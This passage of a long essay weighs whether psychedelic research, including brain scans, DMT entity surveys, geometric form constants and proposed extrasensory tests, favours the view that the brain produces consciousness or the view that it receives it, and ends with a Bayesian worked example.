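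The team recorded only excitatory neurons near the surface of the visual cortex, so they could have missed changes in inhibitory neurons or in cells in a deeper layer where many of the serotonin 2A receptors are. In larger vessels, the longer rise in blood flow was only a trend. Longer-lasting blood flow should also make neurons look more active than they are, so it can't explain human scans in which they look less active. DOI, another hallucinogenic drug that activates the same receptor, shortened the response, so a single correction may not work for every psychedelic.

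Zirkel and colleagues also mention evidence that psilocybin narrows the internal carotid artery in people. This is one of the main arteries supplying the brain, so narrowing it might lower blood flow without any change in the neurons, unless smaller vessels further along compensate.

### Which regions rise and fall together

Most recent studies of psychedelics measure functional connectivity, or how closely the signals from two regions rise and fall together, rather than how active a region is. In *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Girn, Doss and colleagues (2026) combined 11 sets of scans and analysed them all in the same way. According to Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026), the data came from 267 people and more than 500 scanning sessions, and covered psilocybin, LSD, mescaline, DMT and ayahuasca.

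The most consistent finding across the drugs was a stronger connection between networks involved in abstract thinking and those involved in sight, touch and movement. The combined data showed that individual networks "disintegrate" on psychedelics only in some cases. Researchers had often claimed this effect, and in 2018 Seth and colleagues counted it among the field's particularly reliable results. Danilo Bzdok, who worked on the analysis, thinks the drugs "relax the brain's usual top-down control", according to McGill University's *How psychedelic drugs change the brain*.

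None of this can tell us whether brain activity went up or down. If X and Y are the signals from two regions, then for any positive number a and any number b,

r(aX + b, Y) = r(X, Y).

The largest study of psychedelics and the brain neither supports nor undermines Kastrup's claim about lower activity, because it measured correlations between the signals of different brain regions. If one region's signal were a fifth weaker at every moment, its correlation with another region's signal would stay the same.

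The mouse results cast some doubt on connectivity findings too. Zirkel and colleagues simulated a brain of 80 regions and fed identical neural activity through the blood-flow responses they had measured before and after psilocybin. The longer response increased the apparent connectivity between nearly every pair of regions, because a slow signal smooths out quick differences and makes regions look more alike.

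These grounds aren't enough to dismiss the combined analysis, because an effect that raises nearly every connection wouldn't easily produce its more selective pattern. But psilocybin could affect blood vessels more in some regions than in others. In *Here's what psychedelics actually do to the brain* (Landau, 2026), Amy Kuceyeski, who worked on the mouse study, says the combined analysis probably comes as close as possible to the truth about how psychedelics change "fMRI signals". Her claim is limited to those signals, which changes in blood vessels can also affect. Landau adds that the scans cover only a few minutes of experiences that usually last for hours.

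### The argument over signal diversity

Kastrup and the psychologist Edward Kelly argued in Scientific American in 2018 that researchers who couldn't find more brain activity had looked for something else that increased. They complained that journalists then reported these other findings as increased activity. For example, a 2014 study found that activity varied more over time on psilocybin in certain regions, which Beneš and colleagues list as the hippocampi and the anterior cingulate. News reports said that activity had gone up, and one of the study's researchers wrote that the drug had raised its "amplitude (or 'volume')".

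Kastrup and Kelly are right about the news reports, because brain activity can fluctuate more without increasing on average. The researcher's remark is more defensible, since "amplitude" can mean the size of the fluctuations, but most readers would have taken it to mean more activity.

The main argument was about signal diversity, which is how varied and hard to compress a recording of brain activity is. The sequence 0101010101010101 is easy to compress because it is "01" eight times, while 0110100010111001 has no such shortcut. Seth's team had measured signal diversity with the Lempel-Ziv method, which compresses ones and zeros much as the complexity index does, but uses spontaneous activity instead of the response to a magnetic pulse. *A unified model of ketamine's dissociative and psychedelic properties* notes that propofol and deep sleep lower the Lempel-Ziv score. Seth's team found that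 LSD, psilocybin and ketamine raised it above its ordinary waking level, whereas earlier studies using the measure had found only reductions.

Kastrup and Kelly called the increases tiny because they were much smaller than the decreases in sleep and anaesthesia, and added that the increases occurred very near the top of the scale. Seth and colleagues replied in their own Scientific American article that statistical significance and effect size matter, not the raw size of a change. They added that the comparison with sleep and anaesthesia mixed recordings from electrodes inside the skull, from the scalp and from MEG, and that small changes in brain behaviour can have large effects on consciousness.

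An effect size is usually the average change divided by how much people vary. If diversity rises from 0.90 to 0.91 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the effect size is 2, which is very large by the standards of psychology, even though the signal is only about 1% more diverse. So Seth and colleagues are right that a small change can be very good evidence that a drug has done something. But Kastrup and Kelly were asking whether the change is large enough to account for the experience, which an effect size doesn't show.

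Their remark about the top of the scale weakens their argument, though, because if a sober brain already scores close to the maximum, the score can't rise much, however different the experience is. Similarly, a kitchen thermometer that stops at 100°C would show only a small rise if you moved it from simmering water to a hot oven.

The evidence for greater diversity is weakest for psilocybin, the drug with the best evidence of reduced blood flow. *Stroboscopic light stimulation as a controllable probe of the psilocybin state* notes that psilocybin's increase in diversity wasn't statistically significant on any single measure, although 86% of volunteers scored higher on one of them. The results for LSD and ketamine were much clearer.

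Kastrup and Kelly also reasonably object that the theories behind these measures require distant parts of the brain to work together, whereas diversity shows only that their activity is varied. Speech in a crowd is varied even if everyone is on the phone and no one is talking to anyone nearby. The ketamine study in which only spontaneous activity became more complex supports their objection, because the response to a magnetic pulse, which did not become more complex, depends more on regions affecting one another.

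### Whether richer experience costs more energy

Even if psilocybin does lower brain activity, Kastrup's argument also needs his claim that physicalism rules out, on principle, richer experience with less brain activity. That claim fails because neurons can carry more information while firing less. Neuroscientists have suggested several ways this might happen in a real brain.

The brain uses most of its energy keeping itself running, and a mental task adds little. When Epp's volunteers did mental arithmetic, the regions that became more active used only about 3% more oxygen than during a simpler control task. If vivid visions needed a similar amount extra, a 10% drop in blood flow from some other cause could easily hide the increase.

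One suggestion is disinhibition, in which a drug increases some brain activity by weakening other activity that was suppressing it. Carhart-Harris and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the alpha rhythm filters out signals that don't matter for the task at hand. When LSD weakens this rhythm, activity in the visual cortex may build up on its own, causing people to see things with their eyes closed.

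Kastrup answers that the activity behind the visions should still increase, and that the scans don't show this. The LSD scans arguably do, since blood flow rose in the visual cortex, where an increase would make most sense, and rose most in people with the most complex imagery. His reply is stronger for psilocybin, because Rieser and colleagues found no absolute increase anywhere in the brain in 70 people, many of whom reported complex imagery.

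Some parts of a trip don't need extra brain activity either. In the LSD study, people who felt their sense of self dissolve tended to have weaker connections between two regions involved in memory. If some network normally maintains the sense of self, we'd expect people to lose that sense when the network works less well. Kastrup might object that people often describe this as becoming one with everything, which sounds like a gain. But losing the sense of a boundary between oneself and the world can also produce that feeling.

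Another suggestion is that psychedelics change what the brain does while it uses roughly the same amount of energy, just as typing a page of *Middlemarch* takes about as many keystrokes as filling a page with the letter A. *Understanding brain states across spacetime informed by whole-brain modelling* describes evidence that LSD and psilocybin widen the range of patterns that brain activity passes through. *Receptor-informed network control theory links LSD and psilocybin to a flattening of the brain's control energy landscape* reports a change that would make it easier for the brain to move from one pattern to another. "Energy" in that paper is a quantity in a mathematical model, so the result can't settle how much glucose or oxygen the brain uses during a trip. The psilocybin part also used scans from only nine people.

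A third suggestion gives Huxley's valve a place inside the head. Carhart-Harris, Leech and colleagues (2014), in *The entropic brain*, proposed that ordinary waking consciousness depends on the brain suppressing some of its own disorder, and that psychedelics lift this suppression. A later version, called Relaxed Beliefs Under Psychedelics, says that the drugs weaken the brain's expectations. In simplified form, what we perceive is a compromise between what we expect, E, and what the senses report, S:

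perception = (w₁E + w₂S) / (w₁ + w₂).

The weights w₁ and w₂ are how much the brain relies on each. Suppose you expect a white wall to be the same white all over (a tint of 0), but the light from one corner has a bluish tint of 10. If expectation has nine times the weight of the senses, you see a tint of 1 and probably don't notice it. If a drug makes the weights equal, you see a tint of 5. The corner now looks blue, though your eyes send the brain no more than before.

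The idea of relaxed expectations fits Huxley's report that he noticed shades of colour he normally missed, and explains it without Mind at Large. It works less well for elaborate scenes seen with closed eyes, when the eyes send the brain little information. Perhaps memory and imagination supply these scenes, which would fit the stronger connections between thinking and sensory networks. But those connections don't show which networks influence which, so the idea of relaxed expectations is still a hypothesis.

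Kastrup and Kelly answer all such suggestions by comparing psychedelic experiences to dreams. They find it implausible that dreams depend on more brain activity while psychedelic experiences depend on something quite different. But both could depend on which patterns of activity occur.

They also write that a "formidable chasm" separates the richness of psychedelic experience from the modest changes in brain activity found in scans, though they allow that better measurements might partly close it. This gap is real, and it exists for sober experience too. A single point in a typical brain scan covers several cubic millimetres of cortex, which contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, so nobody could work out from such a scan everything a sober person sees when she looks out of a train window.

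## Whether psychedelic visions carry information from outside the brain

A brain scan can't show a whole vision, but the person who had it can describe it, and the description may give clues about where it came from. If the brain receives consciousness and a psychedelic lets more in, the vision might include a fact the person had no ordinary way of knowing, such as the contents of a sealed envelope in the next room. If the brain produces the vision, the content should come from what was already there, and the shapes might reflect how the brain is wired.

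If a vision gave someone a correct fact they couldn't have learned or guessed by ordinary means, that would be strong evidence of an outside source, because a brain can't gain information about something from which no signal has reached it (the data-processing inequality). Vividness is much weaker evidence, since an animated dragon can look as real as a filmed lizard.

### Changing the channel

Between 1990 and 1995, the psychiatrist Rick Strassman gave about 400 doses of DMT to 60 volunteers at the University of New Mexico. He hoped they would have mystical experiences and was surprised by how many reported meeting "beings" instead. A man he calls Ben reported meeting creatures that looked like saguaro cactuses and was convinced that one had put a tracking device under the skin of his forearm.

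In *DMT*, his 2001 book about the research, Strassman compares the brain to a television. In this analogy, a small dose adjusts the brightness, contrast and colour, so people see their own memories and feelings more clearly, as when one volunteer felt the stress of his divorce more directly. A large dose changes the channel, so people stop watching "Channel Normal" and pick up other levels of reality that were transmitting all along. Strassman compares mystical states, which can seem to have no content at all, to the snow between channels.

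Strassman suggests that the other channels might be parallel universes or dark matter, the unseen material that physicists infer from its gravity. He asked the physicist David Deutsch whether DMT could give people access to parallel universes. Deutsch doubted it, because the brain would have to work as a quantum computer, which would require temperatures close to absolute zero. Even if a brain could do this, Deutsch said, it wouldn't feel like looking into another realm. Strassman pursued the idea anyway, saying that he knew too little physics to be held back much by it, but he says he remains sceptical of his own proposal.

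A serious problem with the theory is that it is hard to test. Strassman supposes that the beings use dark matter to operate on people's dark-matter bodies, so Ben's implant would leave no physical trace. An X-ray of Ben's arm therefore couldn't support the theory or count against it.

Strassman considered that the encounters might be waking dreams. He gave up the idea partly because volunteers insisted they could tell the difference, and partly because their stories were stranger, clearer and more consistent than the dreams his therapy patients told him. But he also found that volunteers held back when he offered such explanations, so he began to respond as if the beings were real. Later he would mention other people's encounters to show that he understood. This probably helped frightened people talk, but it was a bad way to find out whether they would independently tell the same story.

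Some of the visions also seem to have come from the volunteers' own lives. In the chapter summaries on his website, Strassman describes Marsha, a black volunteer whose marriage was in trouble. She had hoped to meet her ancestors but found herself on a merry-go-round full of white mannequins. Strassman treated this session as a dream about her marriage. He would say that Marsha was still on Channel Normal and Ben wasn't, but he offers no way to tell their cases apart except by how strange the vision was.

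### Paul Grof on heaven and hell

The psychiatrist Paul Grof bases a different argument for an outside source on mood disorders. Taub (2021), in *Psychiatrist Claims Psychedelic Experiences Come From Source Outside The Brain*, reports that Grof spent four decades studying people with severe depression and mania. Depression feels like hell and mania like heaven, yet Grof says the brain abnormalities go in the same direction in both. He concludes that the brain affects when an unusual state happens and how intense it is, while the content comes from "nonlocal consciousness". In a 2023 talk, *Local and Non-local Consciousness Components*, Grof called the brain a transducer and said the field outside it is presumably a quantum one.

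This conclusion depends on how much the measurements could have detected. Two brains could have similar abnormalities in their chemistry or rhythms while different neurons fire in different patterns, so measuring only chemistry or rhythms could miss differences in what people experience. The researchers who identified what sleepers were dreaming about used patterns of activity.

Drugs also seem to influence the content of experience, since ketamine dreams are much stranger than propofol dreams. It is unclear why the choice of anaesthetic would make such a difference if the brain affected only the timing and intensity of experience.

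Grof and Kastrup also disagree about what happens in the brain, though both infer that psychedelic experiences have a source outside it. Taub writes that, in Grof's account, these states arise when the brain's oscillations exceed their normal range, whereas Kastrup relies on findings that psychedelics weaken those oscillations.

Grof has another argument, which would be much better if the facts supported it. He says that people on psychedelics have ancestral, fetal and precognitive "memories" of things that never reached them through the senses. Someone could check such a claim. If a woman described an accident during her own birth that nobody in her family knew about, and hospital records confirmed it, she would have a strong case. A strong feeling of remembering her birth wouldn't be enough.

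### What 2,561 people met

In the largest survey of encounters with DMT beings, *Survey of entity encounter experiences occasioned by inhaled N,N-dimethyltryptamine* (2020), Davis and colleagues asked 2,561 people online about their most memorable encounter. Most called what they met a being, guide, spirit, alien or helper. The most common emotions were love, kindness and joy, though 41% also felt fear. According to PsyPost, 96% thought the entity was conscious and intelligent, 72% thought it continued to exist afterwards, and only 9% thought it existed entirely within themselves.

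These figures don't show how often people who take DMT meet entities, because the survey was only for people who had met one. Two other studies give very different rates. *Phenomenology and content of the inhaled N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience* analysed 3,778 experiences posted on Reddit, 45.5% of which involved an entity. In *An Encounter With the Other*, Michael, Luke and Robinson (2021) studied people who took DMT in their own surroundings and found entities in 34 of 36 experiences. Reddit users choose which trips to write up, and people in field studies tend to be keen users, so neither rate necessarily holds for everyone.

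The survey also can't show that the beings exist. Even if all 2,561 respondents agreed that the beings seemed real, that would only tell us how convincing the experience is. But the survey does show that the experience is common enough to need explaining, and that many ordinary people sincerely believe they met real beings.

The survey result most useful to the receiver view may be that 19% of respondents, nearly 490 people, said they had received a prediction about the future. Researchers could check such a prediction, but only if it was recorded before the event. People who look back years later tend to remember the predictions that came true, and may remember them as more precise than they were.

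Researchers also disagree about how similar the reports are. Strassman was amazed by how consistent his volunteers' accounts were. But Alan Davis, who led the survey, told Refractor that his team was surprised by how many people described experiences "very dissimilar" to the ones in Strassman's book. In the Reddit reports, the beings included deities (17% of encounters), aliens (16%) and jesters (6.5%). If DMT took people to a real place, their reports would probably share its main features, but someone who believes in a DMT world could say that it is large and that travellers land in different parts of it.

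Culture clearly affects what people see. *Computational spirits* (Mago, Deane and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in psychedelic rituals often meet the kinds of entities they expect from the local culture, though the first encounter also surprises many users.

*Anomalous Psychedelic Experiences* (Luke, 2020) describes a survey in which many people who had taken psychedelic plants or mushrooms said they had met the spirit of the plant or mushroom. Some said the same of DMT, which usually comes from a plant, and a few said it of LSD, which chemists make from a fungal product. Nobody reported meeting the spirit of ketamine or MDMA, which are entirely synthetic. People may find it easier to imagine a spirit in a mushroom than in a molecule from a factory, which seems a likelier explanation than synthetic drugs having no spirits. These drugs also act on the brain differently, so a fair test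 would be to give people synthetic psilocybin and tell half of them that it came from a mushroom.

If the brain makes the beings, we need to explain why it makes beings so often. Roland Griffiths, the survey's senior author, suggests in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Fundamental perception of reality altered after using psychedelic DMT* that we may have evolved to detect other minds because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. Failing to notice a bear could get an animal eaten, while mistaking a bush for one only wastes a little energy.

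Mago and colleagues suggest why a vision made by the brain could feel so much like a stranger. They start from the idea that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. You can't easily tickle yourself, for example, because your brain predicts the touch of your own fingers and weakens the sensation. They propose that psychedelics make perceptions less predictable, including ones that start inside the brain. Since the brain failed to predict these perceptions, it may attribute them to somebody else, and then draw on memory and culture to give that somebody a face. This is a model, not an experimental result, and Mago and colleagues say that it takes no position on whether the entities are real.

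### Stripes, tunnels and spirals

The case for production is more exact for the geometric patterns that people see on psychedelics. In the 1920s the psychologist Heinrich Klüver took mescaline and noticed that the patterns kept falling into a few types, lattices, cobwebs, tunnels and spirals, which he called form constants. Luke writes that later researchers found similar types with LSD, cannabis, cocaine and magnetic pulses to the head. It isn't obvious how a magnetic pulse would give someone access to another realm, so that finding fits production better.

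The mathematicians Bard Ermentrout and Jack Cowan proposed an explanation in 1979, which Paul Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues extended in 2001. It relies on how the primary visual cortex, a sheet of tissue at the back of the brain, maps what the eyes see. Neighbouring points in the visual field go to neighbouring points on the sheet, but the centre of gaze gets far more room than the edges. Suppose a point lies at a distance r from the centre of gaze, in the direction θ. Except very near the centre, its position on the cortex is roughly

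x = ln r, y = θ,

where x and y are distances along the sheet at right angles to each other, in convenient units, and θ is in radians. Doubling a point's distance from the centre of gaze therefore always moves it the same distance along the cortex, about 0.69 units.

Now suppose that a drug makes stripes of activity appear on the cortex while the eyes are closed. The rest of the brain treats activity there as a sign of something in view, so the person should see whatever scene would normally have caused those stripes. To find that scene, we run the map backwards:

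- If the stripes are lines of constant x, at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, then r = eˣ, which gives distances of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Each stripe becomes a ring around the centre of gaze, and each ring is about 2.7 times as wide as the one inside it. This looks like a tunnel.
- If the stripes are lines of constant y, the direction θ is fixed and r can be anything. Each stripe becomes a ray, and the rays spread out from the centre.
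- If the stripes slant, so that x = 0.2y + c for some constant c, then r = eᶜ × e^(0.2θ). This is a spiral, and every full turn takes it about 3.5 times further from the centre.

Three of the shapes people see, the tunnel, the rays and the spiral, come from the same stripes of brain activity at different angles. Each half of the brain handles half of the visual field, so the stripes on the two sides have to line up for the tunnel's rings and the spirals to look complete.

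The model also explains why stripes would appear in the first place. Each patch of cortex tends to excite its near neighbours and inhibit patches further off. Normally a small ripple of activity dies away. If a drug makes the cortex more excitable, ripples of a certain spacing can grow instead. In simplified form,

growth rate = μg − 1,

where μ is how excitable the cortex is, g is how strongly its connections reinforce ripples with a given spacing, and the −1 stands for the natural decay of activity. Say g is 0.5 for one spacing and no more than 0.3 for any other. When μ is 1.8, the growth rate is at best −0.1 and every ripple fades. When μ rises to 2.2, ripples with the favoured spacing grow at a rate of 0.1, while all the others still shrink. An evenly active cortex then breaks up into regular stripes or spots, a little as wind blowing over smooth sand produces evenly spaced ridges.

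Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues added that neurons in this part of the cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and that longer connections tend to link neurons that respond to similar angles. Their version can therefore produce patterns made of fine lines, including Klüver's lattices and cobwebs.

The model is elegant, but the mathematicians knew about Klüver's patterns when they built it, so explaining them is less impressive than predicting them would have been. The model also assumes that drugs make the visual cortex more excitable, which is hard to check directly in people. Still, a single map accounts for several shapes that otherwise have little in common, and researchers had independently established that the visual cortex maps the world in roughly this way.

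Luke objects that the patterns often seem to lie on walls and floors and follow the contours of objects, when one might expect them to float freely. He also points out that some people report seeing more than three dimensions. He found such descriptions in 5 of 142 accounts of ayahuasca on the website Erowid, and in 15% of the site's DMT reports. Finally, he thinks Cowan's remark that people on psychedelics see their own "visual architecture" leads to an absurd regress, in which something inside the visual system looks at the visual system.

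The regress seems avoidable. Nothing has to look at the stripes, because later stages of vision can respond to them as they would to signals from the eyes. Those stages also determine which surface a pattern belongs to, which may be why some patterns appear to stick to the wall. The extra dimensions are more puzzling, but a report of seeing a fourth dimension may show only that the person found the shapes impossible to describe. Researchers could ask such people to solve problems about rotating four-dimensional objects, because success would be hard to fake. Luke is right that the model doesn't explain why activity in the cortex feels like anything, but the idea of a receiver doesn't explain that either.

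A receiver theorist can accept everything in the model and say that the patterns come from the receiver. If a speck seen through a microscope turns when the viewer turns the eyepiece, it is in the eyepiece and not on the slide. Likewise, the shapes of the form constants follow the brain's own map, so they come from the brain. This doesn't show that the brain produces everything else people see on psychedelics, and no one has derived figures such as jesters or machine elves from the layout of the cortex. But the brain does make some psychedelic content by itself, and no one has yet shown that any of it comes from elsewhere.

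### Tests for outside information

People who use psychedelics often believe that they have picked up information in some extraordinary way. Luke cites surveys in which between 18 and 83% of users reported telepathy or something similar while on a drug. In one striking case, mentioned in Psi Encyclopedia's *Psychedelics and Psi*, the parapsychologist Stanley Krippner took psilocybin and had an apparent vision of President Kennedy's assassination a year before it happened. To judge how surprising that is, we'd need to know exactly what Krippner wrote down at the time and how many of other people's visions came to nothing.

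Experiments can answer such questions better. Luke counts only 17 published projects that tested for extrasensory perception under psychedelics, starting in the 1950s. Most used LSD or psilocybin. Results were mixed. In some projects, volunteers repeatedly guessed which of a few symbols was on a hidden card, and those on their first trip got bored. The more successful projects tended to use experienced volunteers and let them describe whatever came to mind.

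Luke's explanation for the failures is believable, since few people would want to guess cards during a psychedelic experience. But he proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs support from new experiments. Free descriptions also make it easier for a sympathetic judge to find a match. A vision of "something tall, with water" would fit both a lighthouse and a fountain. So the judge must not know which picture was the target, and the researchers should decide beforehand what counts as a hit.

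With 17 projects, one or two successes wouldn't mean much in any case. Suppose nobody has extrasensory perception and each project has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.58,

or better than even. Luke is sympathetic to the idea and calls it a promising line of enquiry, but he concedes that few firm conclusions are possible because the experiments were not systematically controlled.

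The computer scientist Marko Rodriguez proposed a more demanding test in *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality* (2006). A volunteer memorises a number that is the product of two primes, takes DMT, and asks the beings she encounters to factor it. If she comes back with a correct factor that she couldn't normally have worked out herself, either someone or something else did the calculation or, Rodriguez adds, the drug greatly improved her arithmetic.

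Rodriguez also describes two harder versions of the test. To test whether the beings' world persists between visits, the volunteer asks them to keep the answer until she returns on a second dose. To test whether everyone visits the same world, one person gives the beings a number that nobody else knows, and a second person takes DMT and tries to get a factor from them. He thinks a single success would be enough.

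The numbers Rodriguez suggests are too small to rule out that a volunteer factored them herself. One is 23467, or 31 × 757. A volunteer who divided it by the primes in order would reach 31 on the eleventh try, so she could find the answer beforehand with a pencil, or perhaps in her head. Researchers would need a number hundreds of digits long, made from primes that a computer had picked at random and kept hidden. They could still check an answer in a moment by multiplying the factors. But it would be hard for anyone to remember hundreds of digits during a DMT trip and bring back more than a hundred, since Rodriguez estimates that a person has about five minutes with the beings.

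The version with two people could be much simpler if it only had to test whether information gets in from outside. The first volunteer would take a random five-digit number into the vision, and the second would try to bring it out. A guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts on average. Rodriguez prefers factoring because a bare number might pass between the volunteers by telepathy, without the beings' help. That matters for studying the beings, but telepathy would be nearly as interesting for the question of whether the brain receives anything.

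Nobody seems to have published a result from Rodriguez's experiment in the 20 years since he proposed it. A success would be sensational, but he recognises that a failure wouldn't settle much. The volunteer might forget the number, the message might not get through, or the beings might not understand arithmetic.

Longer trips would remove one of these excuses. The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences for Decades* describes a method, developed by Strassman and the researcher Andrew Gallimore, that uses a controlled infusion to keep someone in the DMT state for up to an hour. In a preprint called "Traces of the Other", Gallimore, the psychologist Donald Hoffman and Niffe Hermansson propose experiments that would use this method. UC Irvine's *A new theory says DMT entities might be real* (2026) announced the work in June. The Debrief describes the experiments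 as "built to fail", meaning that they could show the idea of an outside agent to be wrong. That would be an improvement on dark-matter implants, but the experiments have no results yet.

The essay *Break Out of the Simulation Day* suggests another test, which wouldn't require the beings to co-operate: looking for "injection pulling" in the brain's rhythms. When a regular outside signal acts on something that oscillates at nearly the same rate, it pulls the oscillation towards its own frequency. If something outside the brain were driving the visions, this effect might show up in recordings of brain activity. The essay's author doesn't expect a positive result. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because different parts of the brain pull on one another's rhythms all the time.

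Success in any of these tests wouldn't prove that consciousness comes from outside the brain. A radio-controlled clock gets the time from a distant transmitter, but its own battery and motor turn the hands. A brain might likewise produce consciousness by itself and occasionally pick up a fact through an undiscovered sense. Success would make the receiver view more believable, since it gives a reason to expect such facts and the production view doesn't, but someone would still have to show that experience came in along with the information.

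### A smell of turpentine

Many people feel no need for tests because the experience itself convinced them. William James knew this feeling from nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. Closer To Truth's *James's Plural Consciousness, Brain as Filter of a Wider Consciousness* explains that James took such experiments as a sign that ordinary waking consciousness is only one kind among many, separated from the others by "the filmiest of screens". He thought mystical states have a noetic quality, meaning that they seem like states of knowledge to the person having them.

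James also wrote down what he had learned on the gas and published some of it in 1882. One line was "What's mistake but a kind of take?" While intoxicated, he thought it expressed a profound unity behind all opposites.

Something similar happened to the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described it in a lecture at Harvard in 1870. He had once inhaled a large dose of ether, determined to record whatever he was thinking as he came round. He seemed to see the truth that underlies all human experience, and he staggered to his desk and wrote it down. When his head cleared, he found that he had written, "A strong smell of turpentine prevails throughout."

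The simplest reading of Holmes's story is that the ether gave him a feeling of discovery without a discovery. A milder version of this happens to sober people in déjà vu, when a new place feels intensely familiar. But Holmes may have grasped something and then failed to put it into words. Ether and nitrous oxide also aren't classic psychedelics, and two anecdotes don't prove that every drug-induced insight is empty.

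In the Zurich trial, music that volunteers had called meaningless came to seem meaningful on LSD, unless they had first taken ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor. So activating this receptor can make a thing feel significant. If a vision feels significant to someone on a psychedelic, that feeling is therefore not reliable evidence that the vision carries information from outside the brain, although it may still do so.

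The conviction can last for years. In Davis and colleagues' survey, more than half of the people who had been atheists before their encounter no longer called themselves atheists afterward. *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes* reports on another survey, in which people's new beliefs had hardly shifted an average of eight years after the experience. People who rated their experience as more mystical had changed their beliefs more.

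Mago and colleagues describe another survey, of 1,606 people who said that a psychedelic had changed their beliefs. The proportion who thought that plants are conscious rose from 26% to 61%, and the proportion who thought this of inanimate man-made objects rose from 3% to 15%. However, the survey was bound to find changed beliefs because it recruited people who reported them, and the participants were recalling their earlier beliefs from memory.

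Studies that question people before they take the drug give better evidence. Mago and colleagues also describe a study of 866 people who planned to attend a psychedelic ceremony. The participants described their beliefs a week before the ceremony, then four weeks and six months after it. On average, they moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind or something like one. The shift towards panpsychism was still there at six months. But the study had no comparable group who went through the ceremony without the drug, so the setting, the other guests and the participants' own hopes may have caused part of the change.

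In a later study, published in 2024, Sandeep Nayak and colleagues followed people who were planning to take psilocybin on their own. Afterwards the participants attributed more of a mind to animals, plants and even rocks, but there was little or no change in how many were atheists or in their views about whether mind and body are separate. The surveys of memorable encounters may therefore exaggerate how much psychedelics change most people's beliefs.

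Even if the changes were as large as anyone has claimed, they would still be facts about the believers. James thought mystical states have complete authority for the person who has them and none for anyone else. He seems right about everyone else, but he is too generous to the person who has the experience. People come out of these states with conflicting beliefs, some in a personal God and others in an impersonal universe where everything is fated, and they can't all be right, however certain they feel. Someone who knows this, and knows that a drug can produce the certainty, has reason to doubt her own revelation as well as other people's.

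## Whether drug effects can favour either view

Some scientists who study psychedelics think their results cannot show where consciousness comes from. In 2018, when Bernardo Kastrup and Edward Kelly used brain scans to question materialism, Anil Seth, Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues replied in Scientific American that their own study was "entirely irrelevant to this metaphysical question". They said the same of every study that compares experience with brain activity, with or without drugs.

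Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021) are more cautious. In *Psychedelics and Consciousness*, they write that psychedelics seem unlikely to help explain how first-person experience can arise at all, which is known as the hard problem of consciousness. They think the drugs can help with the comparatively "easy" problems of how experience, behaviour and brain function are related.

An early reviewer of William James's lecture wrote in volume 8 of the journal *Mind* that evidence could never refute the transmission theory. Harris similarly says that the effects of psychedelics don't rule out a mind beyond the brain, "but then, nothing does", and he regards this as a fault in such views.

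Harris then argues that brain damage counts against the filter view. He can consistently say both, because evidence can count against a claim without ruling it out. A man who still runs marathons at 80 may have smoked forty cigarettes a day since he was 15, but his running makes that much less likely.

Seth and colleagues are probably right that drug effects can't count against an idealist who expects experience and brain activity to match perfectly, since a materialist would expect the same scans. They are wrong about someone who expects experience to widen whenever brain activity falls, because an anaesthetist can check that. They also write that the science of consciousness rests "firmly on materialistic assumptions" and is doing fine. But if its results are irrelevant to metaphysics, its success is no reason to believe those assumptions, since idealists could have run the same trials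 and got the same results.

### Augustine's two bins

Keith Augustine and Yonatan Fishman argue that such evidence counts heavily, in a chapter of *The Myth of an Afterlife* (2015), a collection that Augustine edited with Michael Martin. They defend what they call the dependence thesis, that nobody can have conscious experiences without a functioning brain. This goes well beyond the functional dependence that both sides accept. The receiver view falls under the opposite claim, which they call the independence thesis.

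Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* (2022) describes an exercise that Augustine devised. You label one bin "minds require brains to exist" and another "minds do not require brains to exist". You draw facts about the mind from a bowl and put each one in the bin whose label would lead you to expect it more. Some of the facts concern drugs. The stimulants known as bath salts can bring on a mental disorder, and other drugs can relieve one. Augustine's example of relief is lithium for schizophrenia, though doctors mainly prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder. Augustine thinks anyone who answers honestly will fill the first bin.

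The philosopher Michael Sudduth (2024), in *The Augustine-Braude Bigelow Survival Debate*, states the principle behind this. An observation is evidence for one hypothesis rather than another if we would expect it more on that hypothesis. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a fact is on one hypothesis than on the other. If the ratio is 1, the fact is equally probable on both, so it leaves the odds unchanged and belongs in neither bin. Augustine's players have nowhere to put such a fact, because they have to choose a bin every time.

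The parapsychologist John Palmer, in *Survival and the Mind-Body Problem*, thinks all the facts fit both views equally well. He says dualists "predict" the connections between brain and behaviour just as much as materialists do. Augustine answers that people can make any hypothesis fit the facts by adding assumptions. He thinks the simplest versions of the two views would mostly lead us to expect opposite things.

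### A worked example

Palmer and Augustine may both be right, because the receiver view comes in different versions. Suppose a woman who has never heard of alcohol or any other drug thinks production and reception equally likely, and gives each a probability of 0.5. She knows of three versions of the receiver view and divides its half equally among them:

- On the shaping version, the brain shapes everything in a person's experience, so a drug could change any of it.
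- On the hidden-thought version, a drug affects the body and the senses, but the person's thinking continues intact behind it.
- On the less-is-more version, the mind expands whenever brain activity falls.

Then she learns what drugs do. Let's say that she would have fully expected it on the production view and the shaping version, and that it is impossible on the other two. The overall probability of the evidence was therefore 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. She divides the share of each surviving view by that:

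| View | Probability before | Probability of the drug evidence on this view | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Receiver: shaping | 1/6 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Receiver: hidden thought | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver: less is more | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of the receiver view as a whole has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, because only a third of it was on a version that fits the evidence. The likelihood ratio in favour of production is therefore 3. But the drug evidence has not changed the odds between the shaping version, which James defended, and production. They were 1 to 3 before she heard about drugs (a sixth against a half), and they are still 1 to 3 (a quarter against three quarters).

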